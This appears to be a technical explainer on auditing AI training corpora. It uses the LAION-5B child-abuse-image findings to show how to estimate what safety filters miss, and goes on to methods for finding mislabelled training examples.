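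Besides taking time and money, reviewing large numbers of harmful images can damage reviewers' mental health, according to research cited by Leu and colleagues. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as harm. The three who labelled the images for *UnsafeBench* worked from written definitions and still reached only moderate agreement (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). False positives can also burden the organization that receives the reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, and that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026. The reports had been arriving at over 2,000 a day.

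If the auditor only wants to clean the corpus, she can skip the review and delete everything the query flags. In the example this removes 0.1% of the data, a loss the model's developer would hardly notice. Amazon also removed its flagged items before people had checked them. But all three filters that Leu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. Many of the wrongly flagged pictures showed women playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. For the small network trained on CLIP embeddings, the gap on web images was 17.9 percentage points. Deleting every image such a filter flags therefore removes many more harmless photographs of women than of men.

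## Audits of real corpora and how to measure what they missed

LAION screened its LAION-5B dataset with CLIP embeddings, and outside researchers later searched it again with other tools. Comparing the two searches shows some of what the first one missed. Most auditors don't have a second search to compare against, so they need other ways to estimate how much harmful material their queries missed.

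### The safety tags in LAION-5B

Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to find and remove images that looked illegal. They kept other unsafe images but tagged them so that users could decide what to leave out. For pornography, a small neural network gave each image an unsafe score between 0 and 1 based on its CLIP embedding, and tagged about 3% of all images. For violence, hate and other disturbing content, they used Q16, the CLIP-based classifier that missed many hateful images in *UnsafeBench*.

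An earlier version of the pornography classifier, which did not use CLIP embeddings, caught 96.45% of the unsafe images in a test and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. These rates can't apply to the final tags, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 8% of safe images would have tagged far more than 3% of a mostly harmless corpus.

Schuhmann and colleagues then added the tags to their search page and saw that doing so removed almost all unsafe results. This made them confident that training an image generator on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images", although elsewhere in the paper they warned users not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe subset. The check covered only images that someone's search had returned, so it couldn't show how many unsafe images remained among the billions of others.

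The filter for illegal images was close to a query that joins many concepts with "or". It compared each image with a list of keywords for unwanted content, according to David Thiel, who later led the outside search (interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, 2023). One keyword was "underaged", which Thiel considered a poor choice because people who post abuse images don't caption them that way, and because the word is a legal concept that an image model has hardly learned.

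### The search by the Stanford Internet Observatory

For a while, nobody had confirmed that LAION-5B contained child abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the chief ethics scientist of Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, wrote that people had spent much time looking and found none. Thiel also found none in his first attempt, when he checked a sample that a member of the public had reported as suspicious.

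Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, then combined several methods. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute, worked in these steps:

1. They took images with high unsafe scores in LAION's own tags and submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. These fingerprints are perceptual, so slightly altered copies still match.
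2. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images and could weed out false matches.
3. They looked up the nearest neighbours of the confirmed images among LAION's CLIP embeddings and submitted those to PhotoDNA too.
4. They ran images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise through a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn, which can detect new abuse images, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
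5. They compared the exact fingerprints stored with the dataset against a list from NCMEC, the US organisation that received Amazon's mostly false reports.

Embeddings made this search feasible. PhotoDNA accepted five queries per second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years. Checking even the 3% that LAION had tagged would have taken more than a year.

The neighbour search was especially productive. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the numbers for one segment of the dataset, where the team started from 27 matches and retrieved 2,773 neighbours, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, or 4.5%, to known abuse images. They included 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times. Fewer than one image in a million in the whole corpus was a suspected case, so a precision of 4.5%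 is high. The query used example pictures instead of a phrase, so it didn't need the encoder to represent a word like "underaged" correctly.

In total, the team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. Thiel considered this a significant undercount. Lists of known images are incomplete, unsafe-content classifiers make mistakes, and about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. If abuse images were as common behind dead links as behind live ones, the true number would be 1.4 times the number found. Thiel told Hendrix that the gap might be larger, since hosts probably remove abuse images more often than other pictures. He guessed that the true number was two to five times the number found.

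Most of the confirmed images had unsafe scores above 0.9, so the tags had correctly marked them as sexual content. But the tags didn't distinguish children from adults, and LAION had decided to leave tagged images in the dataset. The high scores are also weaker evidence for the tags than they seem, because the team started its search among high-scoring images.

### The cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and described its original filters as "rigorous" (LAION, 2023). In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). It had received fingerprints of about 16.2 million images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, plus 3,114 from Thiel. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had computed for the whole dataset in 2023, so it could find matches without opening any links, even when the links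 were dead.

| List | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| All lists, without duplicates | 2,236 |

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead. It also argues that this refutes claims of many thousands of such links. But the corpus could have contained more abuse images than that, because the exact fingerprints could not match altered copies of known images or images that nobody had reported. The lists were also incomplete. The two organisations' 16.2 million fingerprints account for at most 1,147 of the matches in the table, so at least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list.

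LAION also removed images by score. For the main version, it removed about 65 million images that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and a caption with suspicious keywords. For a stricter version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed about 176 million. LAION justified 0.95 as the lowest score among the matches, but its own log includes 92 suspected images from Thiel that scored below it. Because the filter joined its two conditions with "and", it also kept any image whose caption had no suspicious keywords, whatever its score.

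In this case the false alarms were useful. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 matches, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions to get a list of links to abuse images. Also removing millions of links to harmless images hides the dangerous ones.

Each tool found things that others missed.

| Tool | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter using CLIP | An unknown number of images, before release | At least the 1,008 images confirmed later |
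| Unsafe scores from CLIP embeddings | Most of the confirmed images, as sexual content | The age of the people shown |
| Neighbours of confirmed images | 88 more matches in one segment | Images unlike any confirmed one |
| Lists of exact fingerprints | Known images, even behind dead links | New images and altered copies |
| Human review | False matches, and new images that a classifier had suggested | Dead links, and images that no tool had selected |

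LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended that dataset creators use fingerprint lists. Thiel likewise told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while collecting the data, with help from a child-safety organisation. To find new images, an auditor still needs a classifier or a query, and someone legally allowed to check the results.

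### Models that read each item

A vision-language model takes both a picture and a text, so it can judge the picture against written rules. *LLAVAGUARD* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents two such models trained to find unsafe images. Each model receives a picture and a policy with nine categories, such as violence, nudity and self-harm, and returns a rating, a category and a short explanation. The policy lists what each category forbids and allows, so an auditor could write that injuries are unsafe except in medical settings.

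Helff and colleagues trained the models to apply such exceptions. They took pictures that people had labelled unsafe, changed the policy to permit the relevant category, and changed the correct answer to "safe". The training data therefore paired the same picture with opposite answers under different policies. CLIP's training captions almost never provide this kind of contrast for "not". Without this training, the underlying model recognised what was in a picture but made little use of the policy.

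The test for exceptions measures the share of these altered cases that a model gets right. A model that called everything safe would score 100%, so Helff and colleagues combine this share with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe pictures:

score = 2 × exceptions correct × balanced accuracy / (exceptions correct + balanced accuracy)

The model that calls everything safe has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so it scores 67%.

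Helff and colleagues report that LlavaGuard was more accurate than earlier safety classifiers and general vision-language models, and better at following different policies. They contrast it with Q16 and similar CLIP-based classifiers, whose categories are fixed during training. But their test set has only 824 examples, too few to establish the very low false-alarm rate that an audit for a rare harm requires.

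Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) took another approach in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* They used detectors to list the objects and other concepts in each image, then counted how often each concept and each pair of concepts occurred. They found child abuse material in a dataset of prompts and human preferences that developers had used to train a measure of image quality. They argue that a tool that asks fixed questions can find only what its questions cover. A concept query has the same limitation, since somebody has to think of the concept first.

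### Filters for text

Developers who filter text for language models often chain several tools, starting with the cheapest. *CuratorKIT*, a library that Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built for cleaning the data used in the later stages of training, first searches for passwords and other credentials by pattern. It then replaces personal information and finally checks for toxic language. The toxicity check works in three ways, depending on the highest of six scores from a trained classifier:

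- Below 0.1, it accepts the text.
- Above 0.5, it rejects the text.
- In between, it can ask a language model to decide.

This saves money because the language model reads only the doubtful cases. The library records why it rejected each text, so a user can sample the rejections and estimate precision. Misses are harder to find because a harmful text that scores 0.05 never reaches the language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for medical, legal and social-science texts, which often discuss sensitive topics without being toxic. This avoids unnecessary checks, but the library then also accepts every harmful text that scores between 0.1 and 0.2.

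Word lists, by contrast, flag too much harmless text. The library can flag words such as "key" and "secret", but this option is off by default because ordinary prose contains them too.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses much larger corpora. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-stage filter from 2025 for this kind of data. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. According to the paper, filters are difficult to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power the filter used.

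Some researchers instead test the model trained on the filtered data. If it can still answer questions about what the filter should have removed, the filter probably missed too much. Casper and colleagues report that filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in two projects, while another team found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for toxic language or narrow topics. However, this test is a slow and indirect measure of recall, because the developer may learn of a problem only after a long training run, and a model may derive dangerous knowledge from documents that were each harmless.

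### Choosing a tool

The time needed to read every item depends on the model. Schuhmann and colleagues computed 312 embeddings per second on one data-centre graphics processor with a large CLIP model. On the same type of processor, the smaller LlavaGuard model took 0.075 seconds per image, or about 13 images per second.

| Task | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Embed all of LAION-5B with the large CLIP model | 5,200 |
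| Read all of LAION-5B with the smaller LlavaGuard model | 122,000 |
| Read only 5 million flagged images with it | 104 |

A new query over stored embeddings takes almost no compute, so it is the better choice for a first pass, especially when the concept is new and nobody has labelled any examples. Thiel's neighbour search shows that a few confirmed examples can work better than a phrase as a query.

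If the auditor has a few thousand labelled examples and will search for the same harm repeatedly, she should train a classifier. It can use the stored embeddings, as the classifiers behind LAION's tags did, so running it takes hardly more compute than running a query. It also learns from the labels which features matter and where to set the threshold, information that a query phrase such as "an injury" doesn't provide.

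A model that reads each item is the better choice when the harm depends on relations, exceptions or context. In principle, such a model can distinguish a stabbing from a cooking accident, which a list of concepts can't. But an outside auditor can usually afford to run one only on the images that the embedding query flags, so her recall still depends on that query.

### Checking a random sample of what the query left

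The simplest way to look for misses is to check unflagged items at random. Suppose the auditor checks n of them and finds nothing harmful. If a share p of all unflagged items is harmful, the probability of this result is

(1 - p)^n ≈ e^(-np)

This equals 5% when np is about 3. If p were larger than 3/n, she would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one harmful item, so she can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

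| Random items checked, none harmful | Highest plausible share | Highest plausible number among 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 150,000 |
| 15 million | 0.00002% | 1,000 |

To show that fewer than 1,000 harmful items remain in 5 billion, an auditor needs about 15 million labels. At ten seconds each, the labeling would take one person about 24 working years.

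She may not get a clean sample even if her audit went well. In the previous section's example, the query found 4,750 of 5,000 harmful items and missed 250. A random sample of 15 million would contain 0.75 of these on average, so the chance of finding at least one is 53%. Finding exactly one raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 1,000 missed items to nearly 1,600. If the sample is clean, the limit of 1,000 implies recall of at least 4,750 / 5,750, or 83%, although actual recall is 95%.

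The rule also explains how people could search LAION-5B and find nothing. With 3,226 suspected images among 5.85 billion, even a random sample of a million images had a 58% chance of containing none of them.

The calculation is valid only if reviewers recognise every harmful item in the sample. If they overlook one in ten, the auditor has to divide the limit by 0.9. If they can't recognise the harm at all, as with poisoned training data that looks harmless, the auditor learns nothing from a clean sample. For child abuse images, most auditors are not permitted to draw such a sample.

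### Sampling by score

An auditor can save labels by sampling more heavily from the items her query nearly flagged. To keep the estimate unbiased, she weights each harmful item she finds by 1 divided by its probability of being sampled. If she checks 2% of a group, each harmful item she finds there counts as 50.

Suppose 200 of her 250 misses are among the 5 million items just below the threshold, and the other 50 are scattered among the remaining 4.99 billion. She can label 200,000 items, so she labels 100,000 from each group.

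| Group | Harmful items | Share checked | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million near misses | 200 | 2% | 4 | 50 |
| 4.99 billion others | 50 | 0.002% | 0.001 | 49,900 |

Four finds among the near misses would give her a rough but usable estimate of 200. If she had spread all 200,000 labels evenly over the corpus, she would have expected only 0.01 finds in total.

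She will almost certainly find no harmful items in the other group, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 150,000 on how many it contains. Sampling by score therefore works well for harm that the encoder partly recognises, but low-scoring items still need millions of labels. These items include harm in styles that the encoder handles badly, such as drawings or blurred thumbnails.

### Planted items and second lists

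An auditor can estimate recall with less labeling by planting harmful items in the corpus and counting how many the query flags. If she plants 300 and the query flags them all, the rule of three puts the miss rate at no more than about 1%, with 95% confidence. If it flags 285, estimated recall is 95%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. The number of labels needed doesn't grow as the harm gets rarer, as it does with a random sample.

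Planting unsafe items in a corpus to measure what a query misses works only if the planted items resemble the unknown ones. People tend to plant clear examples they already know about, which are the easiest to find. An auditor who planted 300 sharp photographs of wounds would still have no idea how many drawings of torture the query misses.

Planted items also test the search index, which can lose items that the encoder scored correctly. A large index usually speeds up the search by compressing vectors or searching only part of the collection, so it finds approximate nearest neighbours. LAION's index compresses each vector from about 1,500 bytes to less than 140, which makes its score slightly wrong, so an image near the threshold can drop out. If the index returns 90% of the items it should and the query's own recall is 95%, the auditor finds about 86% of the relevant items. She can measure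 the loss by comparing the index's results with those of an exact scan for a few queries. She could also use the exact scan for the whole audit, since disks that deliver 5 gigabytes per second can read all of LAION's original embeddings in half an hour.

When someone else has searched the same corpus, the overlap between the two sets of finds gives another estimate. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If one search found n₁ items, another found n₂, and m items are in both, then the second search found the share m/n₁ of the first search's items. Assuming that it found the same share of all harmful items, their total number is

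N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In LAION-5B, Thiel's list matched 1,714 entries. The lists from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation matched 1,147 between them, assuming they had no entries in common. All the lists together matched 2,236 distinct entries, so Thiel's list shared 1,714 + 1,147 - 2,236 = 625 with the other two. The formula gives a total of about 3,100, so the combined lists would have missed around 900.

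This estimate is rough because the two searches were not independent. Thiel's team relied on databases of known images and on the Canadian centre's reviewers, so an image on one list was more likely to be on the other. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But Thiel's list probably includes some images that are not abuse, which would make the estimate too high. The total also excludes images that neither search could have detected.

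### Selection with a statistical guarantee

Database researchers have developed methods that choose a threshold for a required recall. One of them, SUPG, appeared in 2020. The user supplies a cheap score for every item, a reliable but expensive way to label items, a limit on the number of labels, and a target, such as 95% recall with a 5% risk of failure. The method then works in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample that favours items with high scores but includes some from everywhere.
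2. Label the sample.
3. Use the weights described above to estimate recall at each possible threshold, and choose the highest threshold at which recall meets the target even after allowing for sampling error.
4. Return all items above the threshold, plus any harmful ones from the sample below it.

Without the allowance for sampling error, the auditor would choose the threshold that gave exactly 95% recall in her sample, and the true recall would fall below 95% about half the time.

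The scores don't have to be calibrated, or even good. With poor scores, the method should set a lower threshold and return more items, so the user gets more false alarms rather than more misses. This suits concept queries, whose scores are rarely probabilities. But the labels have to be correct, and the sample must contain enough harmful items for the usual bell-curve approximation to hold.

Extreme rarity undermines the second condition. Suppose the auditor uses 10,000 of 100,000 labels on items drawn uniformly at random from 5 billion. Each labeled item then represents 500,000 items. If one low-scoring item is harmful, the estimated number of misses is 500,000. If none is, the bell-curve approximation implies that the low-scoring region contains no harmful items, although under the rule of three it could contain up to 1.5 million. The guarantee is therefore much more convincing for a harm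 that affects one item in a hundred than for one that affects one in a million.

LOTUS, a system from 2024, applies a similar idea to questions in plain language, such as whether a report describes an injury outside a medical setting. Running a large language model on every item would take a lot of compute, so LOTUS accepts clear matches and rejects clear non-matches using scores that take less compute, and sends only the rest to the large model. *CuratorKIT* also divides texts this way, but LOTUS sets its two thresholds from a labelled sample to meet the user's targets for precision and recall.

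LOTUS measures these targets against the large model's answers, which it treats as correct. If the large model recognises 90% of the harmful items and LOTUS finds 95% of those, the auditor gets about 86% of the harmful items, even though LOTUS has met its 95% target.

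## Mislabelled examples: queries for a label that disagrees with its content

In some training data, each item has a label, such as "safe" or "harmful" for the conversations that train a safety filter. An auditor may want to find mislabelled items. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that a model fine-tuned on unsafe conversations marked safe may itself become harmful.

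### What counts as an error

A label is wrong if it names something that the item doesn't show. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection in which each photograph has one of 1,000 labels. They found about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. One "pier", for example, is a suspension bridge. Three other kinds of item can look like errors to a search program:

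- **Items that deserve several labels.** A third of the images show objects from more than one class. The label "computer mouse" on a picture of a desk is correct but leaves out the keyboard and the telephone.
- **Ambiguous items.** One drawing in a collection of sketches is a vague shape that could be a potato.
- **Rare but correct items.** One "airplane" shows the runway and part of the plane's nose, as the pilot sees them.

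The last two examples come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). Labels can also be too broad. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists an agaric labelled "mushroom", which is an error only if the label was meant to name the kind of mushroom.

### The query behind the search

To find wrong labels, the auditor runs the concept query "labelled A AND NOT similar to A". The first half is exact because it only requires looking up the label. Encoders mostly ignore the word "not", so for the second half the auditor scores each item's similarity to A and looks for low scores.

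A query for examples labelled A but NOT similar to A falsely flags every real A that the encoder fails to recognise. Suppose 10,000 images carry the label "dog" and 100 of them show something else. If the detector correctly classifies 95% of dogs and wrongly classifies 5% of other things as dogs, the query flags 95 wrong labels and 495 real dogs, so its precision is 16%. The auditor can remove many of these false alarms by adding "AND similar to B", where B is some other class, because an oddly posed dog often doesn't closely resemble any other class.

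### Confident learning

The method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) present in *Confident Learning* includes this extra condition. It works in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and let it predict the rest. Repeat with different parts until every item has predictions from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take the items that carry its label and average the probability that the classifier gives to that class. The average is the threshold for the class.
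3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable.
4. Flag the item if the chosen class differs from its label.
5. Rank the flagged items by the probability of their label minus that of the best alternative, lowest first.

Here are invented probabilities for eight texts.

| Text | Label | Probability of "safe" | Probability of "harmful" |
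|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | safe | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | safe | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | safe | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | harmful | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6 | harmful | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | harmful | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 8 | harmful | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The threshold for "safe" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.75. The threshold for "harmful" is 0.60. Text 4 reaches the threshold for "harmful", so the method flags it. The classifier also gives text 8 a higher probability of being safe than harmful, but that probability is 0.55, well below 0.75, so the method does not flag it. Comparing predictions with labels would have flagged both. The separate thresholds calibrate the method for each concept, since this classifier is more confident about safe texts than about harmful ones.

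Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and no others if the probabilities are accurate enough and the risk of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. The second condition allows leopards to be labelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard must have the same chance of each wrong label.

### Neighbours and captions

A second method compares each item with its nearest neighbours in embedding space and counts how many have a different label. If text 4 is not labelled "harmful" but four of its five nearest neighbours are, 80% of those neighbours have a different label. The method needs no extra training once the embeddings exist.

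Captions are harder to compare because hardly any two are identical. The simplest check is the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption, which LAION used to filter its collection. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, combine it with neighbours from both sides:

suspicion = d + β × sₙ + γ × sₘ

Here d is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the image and its caption. For sₙ, the method finds the images most similar to this image and averages the distance between their captions and this caption. For sₘ, it finds the captions most similar to this caption and averages the distance between their images and this image. Neighbours count for less if they are far away or if their own captions fit their images badly. The weights β and γ set how much sₙ and sₘ contribute to the score.

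One error Zhang and colleagues show is a photograph of a train whose caption describes a plane from the front. This table compares such an error with correct captions, using invented distances and weights of 1.

| Image and caption | d | sₙ | sₘ | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane on a runway, "an airplane" | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| Train, "a plane from the front" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.75 |
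| View from a cockpit, "an airplane", with similar pictures in the corpus | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| The same view, with no similar pictures in the corpus | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.70 |

Comparing each image with its neighbours can distinguish the cockpit from the train, which image-caption similarity alone can't do. This requires the corpus to contain other cockpit views with similar captions. Otherwise, the nearest images may be car dashboards, in which case the correct caption looks almost as suspicious as the wrong one.

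### Tests on planted and real errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on data with known errors. The table gives AUCs for LEMoN with settings tuned on labelled examples.

| Data and source of the errors | Confident learning | Neighbours | Image-caption similarity | LEMoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes), human annotators | 89.6% | 97.8% | 92.2% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), human annotators | 78.6% | 87.4% | 80.8% | 90.8% |
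| Car models, labels from the web | 60.7% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| COCO photographs, 40% of captions swapped | 71.5% | 76.6% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Chest X-rays, 40% of reports swapped | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.1% | 70.4% |

The low figures for car models and X-rays suggest that all four methods perform poorly when the classes look alike. Confident learning is at a disadvantage on captions because it needs classes, so the experimenters first had to sort the captions into 100 clusters.

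About 40% of the labels in both CIFAR sets were wrong as well, far more than in most real collections. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran LEMoN on four datasets without planted errors and checked its top 200 suspects in each, without knowing which method had picked them. Only 10% of the suspects were real errors in CIFAR-10, 20.5% in CIFAR-100, 25.5% in COCO and 41% in Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. Image-caption similarity did worse on all four, with real errors making up 5.5% to 32.5% of its suspects. So although LEMoN reached an AUC of 98% on planted errors, 90% of its suspects in CIFAR-10 were false alarms. That list was still more useful than a random one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) puts the share of wrong labels in CIFAR-10's test set at 0.8%, and at a similar rate 200 random examples would have contained one or two errors instead of 20.

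Confident learning did better in a human check of ten test sets by Northcutt and colleagues in 2021. Five workers looked at each suspect, and on average 51% of the suspects were errors. ImageNet had 5,440 suspects:

| Verdict of the workers | Suspects |
|---|---|
| The original label is right | 2,524 |
| The suggested label is right instead | 1,428 |
| Both labels are right | 597 |
| Neither label is right | 293 |
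| No majority | 598 |

Only about a quarter of the suspects were clear errors with a ready correction. The 2,916 counted as errors in this study make up 5.8% of the images. Volkov and colleagues found about twice as many wrong labels, even though they did not count images with two correct labels as errors. Confident learning therefore probably missed at least half of the errors.

Guo's own test is close to the bare query "labelled A AND NOT similar to A". He took the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 of his classifiers got wrong and checked their labels against those from Volkov and colleagues. The label was wrong for 61% of them, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% were correctly labelled but showed several objects, and 11% were correctly labelled and showed a single object. Ranking images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label worked about as well, since 58% of the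 labels in a list of the same length were wrong. By these figures, the 1,892 images contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

An auditor should also take embeddings from a model that didn't train on the labels she is checking. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a model on a version of CIFAR-10 with 39.4% wrong labels, then used its embeddings to check each image's label by a vote among its ten nearest neighbours. After two passes through the data, the vote flagged 45% of the images. After 40 passes it flagged 9%, because the model had memorised the wrong labels and moved the embeddings of those images towards the classes they were wrongly assigned.

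Confident learning avoids memorisation by training extra models. In 11 tests by Li and colleagues, it reached an AUC of 96.9%, and 85% of its flags were correct. Li and colleagues' method uses only the finished model. It computes how each example would change the model's weights, then checks whether the pattern of changes fits another class better than the labelled one. Its AUC was 95.8% and 94% of its flags were correct, but it found fewer of the label errors than confident learning did.

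*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for mislabelled test questions by comparing the answers of 114 language models. A question is suspect if stronger models get it "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspect questions, 95% were mislabelled. This is the highest precision of any method here, but few auditors could have 114 models answer every item in a training corpus.

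### Whether the search penalises rare items

Low similarity can come from an unusual item as well as a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that detectors such as LEMoN may flag rare concepts, dialect phrases and images of minority groups, and that deleting these could bias a model.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured who is excluded when DataComp's filter keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other common language. In a sample of 11,000 pictures with one face, software classed 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because groups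 that were already scarce lost the most.

Pass rates alone don't show that the discarded captions were correct, and a filter that discards 70% of a corpus is much harsher than a search for errors. But discarding examples can also reduce a model's accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that when data contains many rare kinds of item, a model may have to memorise individual examples to do well on similar ones later. When Zhang and colleagues trained a new CLIP model on only the million least suspicious of 2.9 million pairs, it did worse than one trained on all of them, though having less data may explain part of this.

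One reply is that mislabelled and rare examples behave differently in training. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a model on half of a dataset until it got every label right, then continued training it on the other half. The model forgot the mislabelled examples from the first half quickly and the rare ones slowly. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, forgetting time identified the flipped labels with an AUC of 94%. But in the simulation that directly compared mislabelled and rare examples, all the mislabelled ones came from common groups, so it didn't test whether the method can find a wrong label on a rare example.

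*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) starts from the assumption that an algorithm can't reliably tell atypical examples from noise within small groups. For example, if nothing else in the corpus resembles the lone cockpit view in the table above, only someone with outside knowledge can tell that its caption is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise sending suspect examples to experts instead of deleting them automatically.

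A vision-language model also has outside knowledge, but Guo's results suggest that it can't fully replace the experts. He counted an image as mislabelled if both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had got wrong, 86% of the flagged images were mislabelled, and the two models together found 68% of the label errors. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, they found only one of the 14 label errors that a human annotator had identified.

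### Harmful text marked safe

The query "NOT similar to safe" means very little because safe texts, unlike examples of dogs, don't resemble each other. They include anything from recipes to tax advice. The auditor has to search for "labelled safe AND similar to harmful". This query finds open threats, but it also returns news reports and medical advice about the same subjects, and it misses harm that looks innocent. *VModA* (2025) describes images in a pornography dataset that were labelled "neutral" although they used ordinary objects to represent sexual organs. The embeddings of these images probably resemble those of the ordinary objects, in which case the query would miss them.

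Some writers also disguise harm on purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people recheck prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers. The reviewers agreed with 72.5% of the labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, whose writers hide their intent behind innocent framing, than among other prompts (18.7% against 7.0%). The risk of a wrong label therefore depends on how well a harmful text is disguised as well as on its being harmful, which violates the assumption behind confident learning.

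Comparing an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours can also miss errors that share a cause. According to *Protect* (2025), many labels in public safety datasets come from keywords rather than a reading of the whole text. If a keyword list marks every threat in a certain slang as safe, the nearest neighbours of such a threat have the same wrong label, so the comparison finds no disagreement. A classifier trained on these labels learns the same mistake.

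Even independent errors are harder to find when the classes are similar. With 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues' method found 97% of the labels that the experimenters had changed to a random species, but only 49% of those changed to a related one. A request for help with a poisoning and a worried parent's question about the same poison are about as similar as two related species.

It may also be unclear what the right label is. Zhu and colleagues found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels in 11 safety datasets, but counting errors requires a standard for what is correct. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose creators had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Some workers treated talk about farts as harmful, while others tested the model with questions about violent crimes. Sometimes both replies they had to choose between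 were harmful. A search for label errors could flag the preferred reply in such a pair, but the label would be correct because it only meant that the other reply was worse.

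## Harmful training data that no content concept describes

Trusting an audit means assuming that a formula over concepts can express the harm. But a harm may fit no formula because it depends on how someone uses an item, arises only when innocuous parts are combined, or comes from the item's effect on a model during training. Even a harm that a formula could describe may come from too few items for a query to isolate.

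### Harm that depends on use or context

A description of a software flaw helps an attacker break in and an administrator fix the flaw. Casper and colleagues write that filtering is hard partly because harmfulness depends on context. They leave open whether filters can limit dangerous abilities, such as offensive hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones, such as defending a network. No concept query can settle such cases, because it uses only the text's embedding, which is the same whoever reads the text.

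Some of the context is in the item itself, so a system that reads the item can use it. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on good and bad advice. The filters were Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and GPT-4o, a language model instructed to score harm. The table gives the share of answers that each filter flagged.

| Answers | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
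|---|---|---|
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |

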